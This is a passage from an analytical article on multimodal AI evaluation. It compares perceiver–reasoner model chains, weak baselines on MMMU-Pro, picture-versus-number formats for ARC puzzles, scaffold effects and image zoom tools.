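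To find where the gains and losses on MMMU-Pro came from, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, GPT-4o with the image, and the chain on each question. On more than half of the questions, all three were right or all three were wrong. In the next largest group, Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone was wrong but GPT-4o and the chain were right. In the third largest, GPT-4o could answer from the image but the chain was wrong, often because of an error in perception or communication. On a few questions, the chain contradicted an answer that the two models had separately agreed on, sometimes correcting a mistake and sometimes introducing one.

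A stronger VLM was not reliably a more useful perceiver. On its own, InternVL3-8B scored 60.1% on MMMU, six points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using it as the perceiver raised DeepSeek-R1's paired score by only 2.3 points, to 69.7%, and lowered GPT-4's by 1.9 points, to 62.7%. This fits the CaptionQA finding that a VLM's accuracy with images poorly predicts how useful its descriptions are.

### SeeingEye's nested loop

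Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*, used confidence to decide when to stop. Their perceiver is Qwen2.5-VL-3B and their reasoner Qwen3-8B, neither with extra training. The system runs one loop inside another:

1. The perceiver looks at the image and writes an initial record of it.
2. It can call a tool that reads text, parses a table or describes one region of the image, and it adds the result to the record.
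3. It rates how complete the record is. If the rating reaches a threshold, or after three steps, it passes the record to the reasoner.
4. The reasoner works from the record and the question, and can run Python code for calculations. It also has up to three steps.
5. If its confidence is high enough, it answers. Otherwise it can write down what is missing and send the record back to the perceiver, which starts another round.

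The outer loop runs at most three times, and the reasoner must answer in the last round. A question can therefore take up to 18 steps, while a VLM alone would need one call. The reasoner's instructions set its threshold at 90% confidence. Both thresholds depend on the models' own estimates, so an overconfident reasoner will stop before it has the detail it needs.

The record, which Zhang and colleagues call a structured intermediate representation, has three fields: a full description of the visible text, numbers, objects and layout; the perceiver's confidence (low, mid or high); and the reasoner's request for more information. The perceiver revises the same record in each round instead of starting again. Its instructions forbid it to answer the question, calculate anything or fill in blanks, which should keep the reasoning out of the description. The whole account of the image sits in one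 text field, so the record is closer to a caption with notes attached than to the object that Zhang and colleagues say the reasoner can query.

The main example is a photograph of a church, with a question about the animal in a poster. The first record describes the building but doesn't identify an animal. The perceiver calls the region tool, which lays a four-by-four grid over the image, selects the part with the poster and describes only that part. The new description mentions a person holding a dove. The perceiver adds this to the record, and the reasoner answers the question. The outer loop ran only once. The reasoner didn't have to request more information, because the perceiver had the question from the start and could detect that its record lacked the answer.

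| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, question inside image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.33 | 25.82 | 24.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.11 | 23.60 | 23.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.56 | 32.93 | 28.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.00 | 38.99 | 31.72 |
| V* guided search | 14.78 | 11.79 | 10.40 |
| OpenManus | 50.67 | 18.18 | 16.15 |
| SeeingEye | 60.78 | 44.62 | 33.33 |

In these results, a chain with about 11 billion parameters beat a 32-billion-parameter VLM by nine points on MMMU. On MIA-Bench, a test of following complex instructions about images, the chain scored lower than the 32B model, at 84.10% compared with 89.60%.

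Zhang and colleagues also report a large benefit from dialogue. On the MMMU-Pro questions that appear inside an image, they give scores of 34.21% with one round, 36.84% with two and 44.62% with three. But in their main results, they list 44.62% as the score on the standard questions and 33.33% as the score on questions inside an image, so one of the labels must be wrong. If the three-round score belongs to the standard format and the other two do not, the apparent ten-point gain may come mostly from easier questions. Even without this problem, the test would measure the combined effect of dialogue and repeated use of visual tools, since each extra round gives the perceiver more chances to inspect the image.

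### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The comparison with the 32B model uses a score of 51.56% for that model, but other measurements of it are much higher. Zhang and colleagues also report 60.67%, in a cost comparison that uses the "best of three runs". With that score, the chain's lead shrinks from 9.2 points to 0.1, with both systems costing a little over one US cent per question. Rerunning a test with about 900 questions would rarely change the total by nine points, so "best of three" probably means that a question counted as correct if any of three attempts was correct. That would favour the VLM, because a user without the answer key wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

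The developer's own figures are a stronger challenge. In its model card for the 32B model, Qwen, the model family's developer at Alibaba, lists 70% on MMMU and 49.5% on MMMU-Pro. The 7B model's results show how widely scores for one VLM can vary:

| Who measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 58.6 | 38.3 and 41.0 |
| Gou and colleagues | 57.3 | |
| Huang and colleagues | 54.0 | 39.8 |
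| vLLM | 51.2 | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 51.1 | 23.6 |

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen's lower MMMU-Pro figure, and Qwen's model card for the 7B model gives the higher one. Both report 58.6% on MMMU for the 7B model, which is higher than the 51.56% that Zhang and colleagues report for the 32B model.

Differences in test format explain only a small part of the spread in MMMU-Pro scores. The benchmark's official overall score averages the results on ten-option questions and on questions shown inside an image. Huang and colleagues don't name their format, but their 56.7% for GPT-4o is closest to the 54.0% that Yue and colleagues measured with ten options. Zhang and colleagues probably used ten options for their standard column, since their 38.99% for GPT-4o-mini almost matches the 39.9% that Yue and colleagues found with ten options and is far below the 55.3% they found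 with four.

That leaves a gap of 16 points, between 39.8% and 23.6%, for the same model on what seem to be the same questions. The lower score is also implausible. Qwen2-VL-7B, the model's predecessor, scored 34.1% with ten options in the tests by Yue and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' own set-up, the smaller 3B model did better than the 7B model. And Huang and colleagues measured 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any images, only 0.8 points below the lower score, so the images added almost nothing in that test.

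The cause is unclear. The model might have hit a limit on output length, or written correct answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. Yue and colleagues suspected formatting trouble when a prompt to reason step by step lowered the score of another VLM, VILA-1.5-40B. The problem seems to have affected the Qwen models more than GPT-4o-mini. The MMMU figures, at least, needn't be due to carelessness, because vLLM got nearly the same 51% for the 7B model with a common test program and default-looking settings.

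Let c be the chain's score, b the reported baseline, and b\* the score that the baseline model reaches with a good set-up. The reported gain splits into two parts:

c − b = (c − b\*) + (b\* − b).

The second part measures how much of the baseline's performance the testers failed to elicit. With Qwen's 70% as b\*, the chain's 9.2-point lead over the 32B model splits into −9.2 points, the chain's deficit against b\*, and 18.4 points, the elicitation shortfall. The deficit isn't a fair estimate of the difference between the systems either, because the same test conditions may have held back the chain. A fair comparison would elicit both systems with equal care.

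Chaining probably helps SeeingEye's own perceiver, but less than reported. On MMMU, the chain scored 12.5 points above the 48.33% that Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 7.7 points above the 53.1% in Qwen's technical report. The MMMU gain from DeepSeek-R1 in Be My Eyes shrinks slightly less, from 13.4 points to 8.8, when Qwen's figure replaces the paper's baseline.

A weak baseline makes the pipeline look more valuable and the single model look less capable than they are. A reader who took 51.56% as the 32B model's limit would underestimate it by 18 points, which it can gain without a second model. When a chain beats a VLM by a wide margin, comparing the VLM's baseline with the developer's published score is an easy first check of whether the VLM was tested fairly.

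The problem persists with newer models. *Multimodal understanding*, a results page from Interfaze, which sells its own models, puts the company's two models first on MMMU-Pro. It lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 56.2% and GPT-5.4 Mini at 42.0% on the standard questions. Vals AI's independent *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026) lists the same models at 83.0% and 79.3%. Vals AI's test is easier because it used four options, but moving from four options to ten lowered no model's score by more than about 15 points in the tests by Yue and colleagues, and the gaps here are 27 and 37 points.

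### Chains that score below a single model

V* guided search, which searches an image for the details relevant to a question, scored 14.78% on MMMU in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Random guessing gives 22.1%, and the gap is too large to be bad luck. Most likely, many of the outputs contained no answer the grader could use. The score is therefore weak evidence about guided search and no evidence about what V* can find in an image. In a more recent case, Vals AI's leaderboard lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.77%, close to chance, and the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash at 81.91%.

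OpenManus's failure is more informative because it was clearly answering some questions. Zhang and colleagues adapted OpenManus, an open-source toolkit for building agents, to use Qwen3-8B as the main model and Qwen2.5-VL as a tool the main model could call. It scored 50.67% on MMMU, close to the 7B VLM alone. On the standard MMMU-Pro questions it scored only 18.18%, below the suspiciously low scores of the 3B and 7B VLMs, while SeeingEye, built from nearly the same models, scored 44.62%.

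Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the way the models communicate. In OpenManus the reasoner receives a tool's output as finished text, while in SeeingEye it can have the perceiver revise the record. That may be part of the explanation, but they adapted OpenManus themselves, and a pipeline can be a weak baseline just as a single model can. The result does show that giving a language model access to a VLM does not guarantee a higher score. The language model has to decide when to call the VLM, ask a useful question and interpret the reply, and a mistake at any of these steps can lower the score by more than the extra reasoning raises it.

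Extra steps can also lower the score of a single VLM. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares direct answering with its own method and eight others that add intermediate reasoning. On ten-option MMMU-Pro, direct answering scored 37.51%. Seven of the eight other methods scored lower, and the worst, ICoT, lost 5.4 points. On the original MMMU, four of the eight raised the score and four lowered it, with ICoT losing 7.7 points. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the results give no reason to expect that a longer procedure will usually beat a direct answer.

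### MMMU-Pro in late 2026

Single models now score much higher on MMMU-Pro than these chains did. The best score in Be My Eyes was 58.5%, from DeepSeek-R1 with InternVL3-8B. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's leaderboard of September 1, 2026 with 90.64%, slightly above the 88.6% that Yue and colleagues estimated for the best human experts on the four-option questions. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, another independent leaderboard, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

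A perceiver–reasoner pair has little room to improve on such scores, since a model that answers nine in ten questions correctly from the image can gain at most ten points. Relying on a text description could also make it miss some questions it now gets right. The large gains of 2025 came from VLMs that reasoned much worse than the best text-only models, and that gap has mostly closed among frontier models. No published test seems to cover a pair built from these newest models, so a small gain remains possible.

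Models can still misread images even though MMMU-Pro is saturated. Claude Fable 5.1, which leads Vals AI's MMMU-Pro list, scores 46.2% on Chartography. Gemini 4 Argon now leads Chartography with 71.6%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, and the previous leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Chains have more room to raise scores on Chartography than on MMMU-Pro, if the reasoner's questions lead the perceiver to correct its misreadings.

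Cost is the other reason to pair models. *Giving the Most Cost-Effective Reasoning Engine a Pair of Eyes* (2026), a blog post from August, describes adding a separate perception layer to DeepSeek V4, a text-only model released in April. The smaller version of V4, V4-Flash, costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, about one thirty-sixth the price of Claude Opus 5. Pairing makes sense for someone who already relies on an inexpensive text-only model and occasionally needs it to handle an image.

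Even this use is becoming less common. GLM 5.3 Flash accepts images directly, costs $0.15 and $0.50 per million tokens, and scores 86.01% on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, also accepts images, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page, so its users no longer need a separate vision model.

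## Separating looking from reasoning within one task

A pipeline can raise a score even when the same model describes the images in one step and reasons about them in the next. In Be My Eyes and RAPID, most of the gain came from adding a second model that reasoned better. If GPT-4o both describes the images and solves the puzzle, an improvement can't come from a second model, so it suggests that a single prompt left part of GPT-4o's ability unused. The remaining failures can show whether perception or reasoning limited the score.

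### Describing each image on its own

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate looking from reasoning on ARC-style puzzles. These puzzles are easy for people, and researchers often take a model's low score as evidence of weak reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were misreading the pictures. They point out that people also find ARC puzzles much harder when they see them as lists of numbers instead of coloured grids.

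The pipeline has two stages. In the first, a VLM describes each image in a separate call, without access to the puzzle's other images. In the second, a VLM receives all the images with their descriptions and works out the answer. For a demonstration with input image x and output image y, the second stage receives (x, d(x), y, d(y)), where d(x) and d(y) are the descriptions.

Describing each image separately keeps the reasoning out of the first stage, because the rule of an ARC puzzle shows only in the difference between input and output. A VLM given both grids might write that the green shape has turned by 90 degrees, which is most of the solution. Given one grid, it can only report a green shape and its position. Unlike the reasoners in the chains described so far, the reasoner here also has the images, so it can look up a detail that a description left out.

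The tests used three datasets. Mini-ARC has small grids with few colours, and the model has to produce the exact output grid. Bongard-LOGO shows two sets of drawings, one of which shares a concept, and the model has to decide which set a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows six scenes in which various objects do or don't activate a pink board. The model then has to classify new combinations of objects as activating the board, not activating it, or undetermined.

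| Dataset | Model in both roles | Single prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

In a further test on ACRE, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, did the reasoning. This pair scored 82.5%, while GPT-4o alone scored 93%. Using GPT-4o's descriptions closed about 60 points of the 71-point gap between the two models. GPT-4o described each scene without access to the others, so it could not have included the rule in its descriptions.

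### A formula for the score

A simple model shows why better perception can have such a large effect. Let p be the probability that the model correctly perceives everything the puzzle requires. Let r be the probability that it reasons its way to the right answer after correct perception, and g the probability of a lucky right answer after a misperception. Then

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·g.

Suppose that p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and g = 0.1. Accuracy is then 0.40 + 0.05, or 45%. If separate descriptions raise p to 0.75, accuracy rises to 0.60 + 0.025, or 62.5%, although the model reasons no better. In general, raising p by Δp adds Δp·(r − g) to accuracy, which equals r when perception is perfect. Better perception therefore helps little if the reasoning that follows is hardly better than guessing.

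A small improvement in accuracy on each image can raise p a lot. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs and a test input has seven images. If the model reads each image correctly with probability q, and errors on different images are independent, then p = q⁷. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.96 raises p from 0.48 to 0.75.

The formula assumes that r and g stay the same when p changes. If puzzles with hard-to-read images also tend to have harder rules, the puzzles that the model newly perceives correctly will have a lower r than the rest, and the formula will overstate the gain. A description could also make the reasoning easier, for example by listing objects in a convenient order, and part of the gain would then come from a higher r. The formula also treats perception as either right or wrong, but a model may misread one cell that doesn't matter for working out the rule.

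### Where the failures occurred

To find out which step had failed, Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 tasks. They divided the work into four steps: perceiving the demonstrations, inferring the rule, perceiving the test image and applying the rule. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Combining the two perception steps and the two reasoning steps gives these counts:

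| Sample | Correct | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, single prompt | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, single prompt | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, single prompt | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, two stages | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o as perceiver | 41 | 0 | 9 |

On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Under the earliest-step rule, a task with a perception error can't also count as a reasoning error, so some reasoning failures become visible only once perception succeeds. The rise in reasoning errors therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions made GPT-4o reason worse. Of the net 15 tasks that no longer failed at perception, 7 became correct answers and 8 became reasoning errors.

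The counts also give a rough estimate of r. On Mini-ARC, g is close to zero because a misread grid will hardly ever lead to an exactly correct output grid. With a single prompt, 11 of the 50 tasks had no perception error, and GPT-4o solved 6 of those (55%). With two stages, it solved 13 of the 26 tasks without perception errors (50%). On Bongard-LOGO, which has two possible answers, a model that misreads a drawing will still be right about half the time. Setting g to 0.5 gives r = 0.83 for the single prompt and 0.81 for two stages. On both datasets, the gain is consistent with an increase in p and hardly any change in r.

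These estimates also imply that perfect perception would not turn every perception failure into a correct answer. Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception, and with a single prompt the share in their samples was 103 out of 120. But if GPT-4o solves only about half of the Mini-ARC puzzles that it perceives correctly, then with perfect perception it would still get roughly half of the 39 perception failures wrong because of reasoning errors, and its score would rise only to around 50%.

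### Hints, guesses and small samples

The description prompts tell the VLM to look for things people notice, such as objects and their colours and shapes. Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any gain must still come from perception because the pipeline doesn't make it easier to infer the rule. Deciding which features matter is part of finding a rule, and a solver that considers whole objects has far fewer rules to try than one that considers every cell. The hints also come from people who know the benchmark, so the first stage brings in information that is in neither the image nor the question. A single prompt with the same hints would be a fairer baseline, since it would separate the effect of the hints from that of the extra calls.

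The ACRE result for LLaVA-1.5 alone is weak evidence for a different reason. Choosing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, so the two-stage score of 34.5% is about the same as guessing, and the single-prompt score of 22% is worse. LLaVA-1.5's score of 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions is much better evidence, because it is far higher than guessing would produce.

Some of the samples are small. The Bongard-LOGO test probably had only 100 tasks, since the sample of 100 has the same scores as the full test. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 11-point gain is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be luck. The Mini-ARC scores are consistent with 12 and 30 correct answers out of 149, a difference of about three standard errors. The models are also old (LLaVA-1.5 is from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024), so the results show how to locate a bottleneck but not where it is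 in current models.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan, 2024), avoided the problem of hints by using oracle descriptions, as the Concadia test did. Its scenes were computer-generated, so the data already listed every object and its attributes. The researchers gave this list to a language model and the image to a VLM built around the same or a related language model. On CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple solids, GPT-4 with the list scored about 17 points higher than GPT-4V with the image. On PTR, whose objects have several parts, Flan-T5 with the list beat its VLM counterpart by about 18 points. With neither image nor list, the models scored 36.85% on CLEVR, against 36.86% expected from chance, so they had not memorised the answers.

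In the formula, the list sets p close to 1, but it also makes some of the reasoning easier. On CLEVR, Nagar and colleagues found the widest gaps for questions about whether an object exists or what colour it is, which the model can answer by looking up an entry in the list. On counting questions, the VLM version of Flan-T5 did better than the text version.

### Finding the rule in pictures and applying it in text

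Developers usually present ARC grids to models as lists of numbers, each standing for a colour. Although such a list describes the picture perfectly, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) found in *Think Visually, Reason Textually* that showing models the picture helps with one half of the task and greatly harms performance on the other.

They split each puzzle into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model studies the demonstrations and writes down the rule. In the second, it applies the rule to the test grid. Either call can use numbers or pictures. The pictures show each number as a coloured square, with white lines between the squares. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC benchmark, the results were:

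| Model | One call, numbers only | Rule from numbers, applied to numbers | Rule from pictures, applied to numbers | Rule from pictures, applied to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

(The paper's prose gives slightly higher scores for Gemini than its table, which is the source of the figures here.)

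For o4-mini, splitting the task without pictures raised the score by only a quarter of a point. Finding the rule from pictures raised it by another three points, to 45.5%. When o4-mini also had to apply the rule to pictures, its score fell to 25.0%. The rule was the same in both cases, so the loss of 20.5 points came from the second step, applying the rule. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often confuse neighbouring cells in a picture of a large grid. Such errors matter little for recognising a rotation, but a single wrong cell makes the output grid incorrect.

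One of their examples shows why pictures can help with finding the rule. The input grid has a coloured cross separating four shapes, and the output is the four shapes pushed together without the cross. GPT-4o concluded from the numbers that the rule was to cut away the empty rows and columns around the edge, but from the picture it correctly described removing the cross and moving the shapes towards the centre. Two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart in a list of numbers, which makes a vertical bar harder to recognise as one object.

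Zhang and colleagues also used pictures to check the answer. After the model produces an output grid in numbers, the program draws it, and the model judges whether the new input and output follow the same pattern as the demonstrations. If not, the model tries again, up to three times. This visual check raised o4-mini's score from 42.25% to 44.75%, compared with 43.25% for a numeric check. GPT-4o scored 12.0% with the visual check and 8.75% with the numeric one, while Gemini's two scores were less than a point apart. With both the visual rule and the visual check, o4-mini reached 46.75%, Gemini 42.25% and GPT-4o 14.5%.

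Finding the rule from pictures raised the scores of all three models by three points or slightly more. On 400 puzzles, three points are 12 puzzles, and the standard error of a score near 45% is about 2.5 points. The paper also reports two scores for o4-mini with numbers alone, 42.25% and 40.5%, which suggests that repeating the test can shift the result by nearly two points. The gain is small but probably real, because all three models improved. Applying the rule to pictures lowered the scores of Gemini and o4-mini by far too much to be noise.

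The two steps are also not fully separate. The prompt for the second call includes the demonstrations and presents the rule as a suggestion, which the model should check and replace if it is wrong. The second call can therefore solve a puzzle even when the first produced a bad rule, so the test may understate how much the quality of the rule depends on the format.

### When the picture hides what the model understood

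*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap between scores on puzzles given as numbers and as pictures. The study used ConceptARC, which has 480 fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as inside and outside. In the picture condition, the model received the whole puzzle as images but still had to write the output grid as numbers.

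| Model | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People scored 73% on the pictures. Judged by its picture score alone, o3 looks almost incapable of solving these puzzles, but it did better than people when given numbers instead. Python helped mainly by letting o3 use image-processing programs, which is related to cropping and zooming.

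Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, and judged by hand whether it was the intended one. With pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%, so its score understates the number of puzzles it understood by a factor of about four. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which makes the answer wrong even when the rule is right.

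Scores on the number version can overstate how well a model reasons. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. Some rules used the size of the numbers that stand for colours. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number. That rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

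A perceiver can also lose details by abbreviating. *LMM Modality Transfer* (2026) reports a test in which a model described pictures of coloured grids in text. For five-by-five grids, it usually wrote out every cell. From about seven by seven upwards, it more often left out the full grid or gave only the first few rows, sometimes noting that a complete version was available on request. A reasoner given such a description would fail because it lacked the missing cells, although the perceiver might have supplied them if the prompt had asked for every cell.

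#### Larger grids reverse the result

Models sometimes do better with a picture than with numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of a game from ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small games without instructions, where the model has to discover the controls and the goal by playing. When Gemini received the screen as 4,096 numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves without finishing the level. With a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, and with an added description of the layout, it took 12. When it could also write search programs in Python, it took 6, compared with about 10 for people.

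This was one trial on one level, so the exact numbers mean little. The reversal still fits the split Zhang and colleagues found. A move in a game requires a general grasp of where the walls and objects are, while an ARC answer must be exact in every cell. The screen is also more than four times as large as the largest ARC grid, which has 900 cells, so its structure is harder to recover from a list of numbers.

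Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. One piece of evidence is that Gemini failed a harder level of the same game with screenshots alone and solved it in six moves when it also had a written briefing. But the briefing explained what each object was for and how the game worked. Working that out is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the briefing supplied some of the reasoning as well as the perception. The objection to the hints in the two-stage study applies more strongly here.

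#### Using several formats at once

If some puzzles are easier as pictures and others as numbers, a system can try both. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that did this on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original benchmark. For each puzzle, the system collected up to 29 attempts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model worked from numbers, in some it received a drawing of the puzzle as well as instructions, and in some it wrote a program to transform the grid. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then compared the attempts and chose the two final answers that ARC-AGI-2 allows.

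The system scored 72.9%, while the next-best leaderboard entries scored about 54%. It cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9%. Much of the improvement may come from making many attempts and selecting well among them, so the overall score doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

On 130 test grids for which the system ran all 29 attempts, the drawing-based attempts solved 17 that the number-based ones missed, and the reverse was true of 13. Six grids were solved only with drawings, two only with numbers and seven only with programs. In one puzzle, which involves magnifying a small region, 7 of 10 attempts with drawings succeeded, compared with 1 of 8 with numbers and none of 11 with programs. That gap is unlikely to be luck, but luck may explain a few of the grids that only one type of attempt solved, since the system made two more attempts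 with drawings than with numbers.

Small formatting choices also affected results. Land compared nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice reduced performance by around 10%. In early experiments, slightly distorted drawings worked better than exact ones. Land suggests that exact drawings made the models go back to reading cell by cell instead of looking for shapes.

### ARC-AGI scores at the end of 2026

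AI systems now score much higher on these puzzles than they did in the early experiments. Land's system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried that benchmark's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry of the 2025 competition scored 24%. On December 4, 2026, the organisers announced a winning score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%, with systems that run offline.

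Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which scores a system by how few moves it needs compared with people. The best verified score for a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol led (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

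As Beger and colleagues note, nearly all ARC evaluations give the model numbers, and ARC-AGI-3 also supplies each screen as a grid of colour numbers. A score of 91% or 100% from numbers doesn't show whether a model could read the same puzzle from an image. The very low scores on ConceptARC with images come from 2025 models, and newer models may well do better.

A model can also fail these benchmarks because of its scaffold, rather than its perception or reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% only with a scaffold that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Its best score with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, was 62.7%. At medium reasoning effort, the scores were 98.4% and 38.6%, respectively. OpenAI had already found the same problem with GPT-5.6, whose scores tripled with these two functions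 turned on (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Zeng and colleagues also changed how the model works through a game. In their scaffold, the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens on screen, and uses the program to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% under the standard scaffold. The scaffold also reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This helps somewhat but can't account for the 82-point difference. In the formula, a model that forgets what it has learned about a game has a low r, even if it sees every screen correctly and could reason well from a complete record. An evaluator who estimated r from the standard scaffold would have mistaken a memory problem for a limit on reasoning.

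## Giving the model tools to crop, zoom and compute

A VLM that misreads a whole chart may read an enlarged part of it correctly. In most of the chains described so far, the designers decided in advance when the perceiver would process the image, or another model prompted it to do so again. A VLM with tools can decide for itself when to examine the image further, by requesting a crop or writing a short program that measures something in it, and it receives the result before it answers.

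### How the loop works

Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, published code for a simple version. Their guide comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and its test results date from July 2026. The loop has four steps:

1. A program shrinks the image, if necessary, to the size at which the model will process it. It sends this copy to the model with the question and the image's dimensions.
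2. The model either answers or requests a zoom, by giving the four edges of a rectangle in pixels.
3. If the model requests a zoom, the program finds the same rectangle in the full-resolution original, cuts it out and enlarges it to the largest size the model accepts.
4. The program adds the crop to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which returns to step 2.

The loop normally ends when the model answers. If the model is still zooming after 20 rounds, the program prompts it to answer using what it has received so far.

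A code tool works in the same way, except that the model writes a program and receives its output. This can replace a judgement by eye with a calculation. Take the growth-chart question from Chartography. If a program locates the gridlines for heights v₁ and v₂ at pixel rows p₁ and p₂, and the curve at row p, the height is

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

Suppose the 100 cm line is at row 620, the 110 cm line is at row 520, and the curve passes through row 615 at age four. Then v = 100 + 10 × 5/100 = 100.5 cm. Each row represents 0.1 cm, so the program could misplace the curve by five rows and its answer would still be within the accepted range. The model still has to pick the right curve and match the labels to the right gridlines.

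### What an enlarged crop recovers

Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Vision*. Each patch becomes one visual token, so an image W pixels wide and H pixels high uses ⌈W/28⌉ × ⌈H/28⌉ tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 visual tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older ones accept at most 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. Larger images are scaled down to fit.

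An image of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 × 1449 for a recent model, which is 45% of the original pixel count, and to 1456 × 819 for an older model, which is 14%. An axis label 12 pixels high in the original is only about 8 pixels high in the recent model's copy, less than a third of a patch. If the model zooms in on a region of 400 × 225 pixels around the label in the original, the crop is enlarged to 2576 × 1449, and the label becomes about 77 pixels high, or nearly three patches.

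The information argument from the one-way chains needs a small change here. Let X be the original image, X′ the shrunken copy and C a crop from the original. Then

I(Y; X′ | Q) ≤ I(Y; X′, C | Q) ≤ I(Y; X | Q).

Unlike a text description of X′, a crop from the original image can contain more information about the answer than X′ does, because it restores detail that shrinking removed.

If the image is small enough to need no shrinking, X′ equals X and the crop adds no information. Zooming can still help, as in the guide's main example, a chart of monthly production for six product lines. The chart was 1,325 pixels wide and 777 high, and the program sent it at full size. The model had to tell whether Widget-A or Widget-E was higher in month 48, where the plotted lines are about 8 pixels apart and close to crossing. Claude Fable 5 was wrong in 36 of 40 runs without the tool and right in all 40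 runs with it.

Yasser and Abrams write that a gap this small "physically cannot be resolved at patch granularity". That seems too strong, because a token is computed from all the pixels in its patch and could record where a line runs within the patch. The error rate also suggests that the model misread the lines rather than lacked the information to tell them apart. A model that couldn't tell them apart and guessed would be wrong about half the time, but Fable 5 was wrong 90% of the time. It usually described the nearby crossing as if it had already happened.

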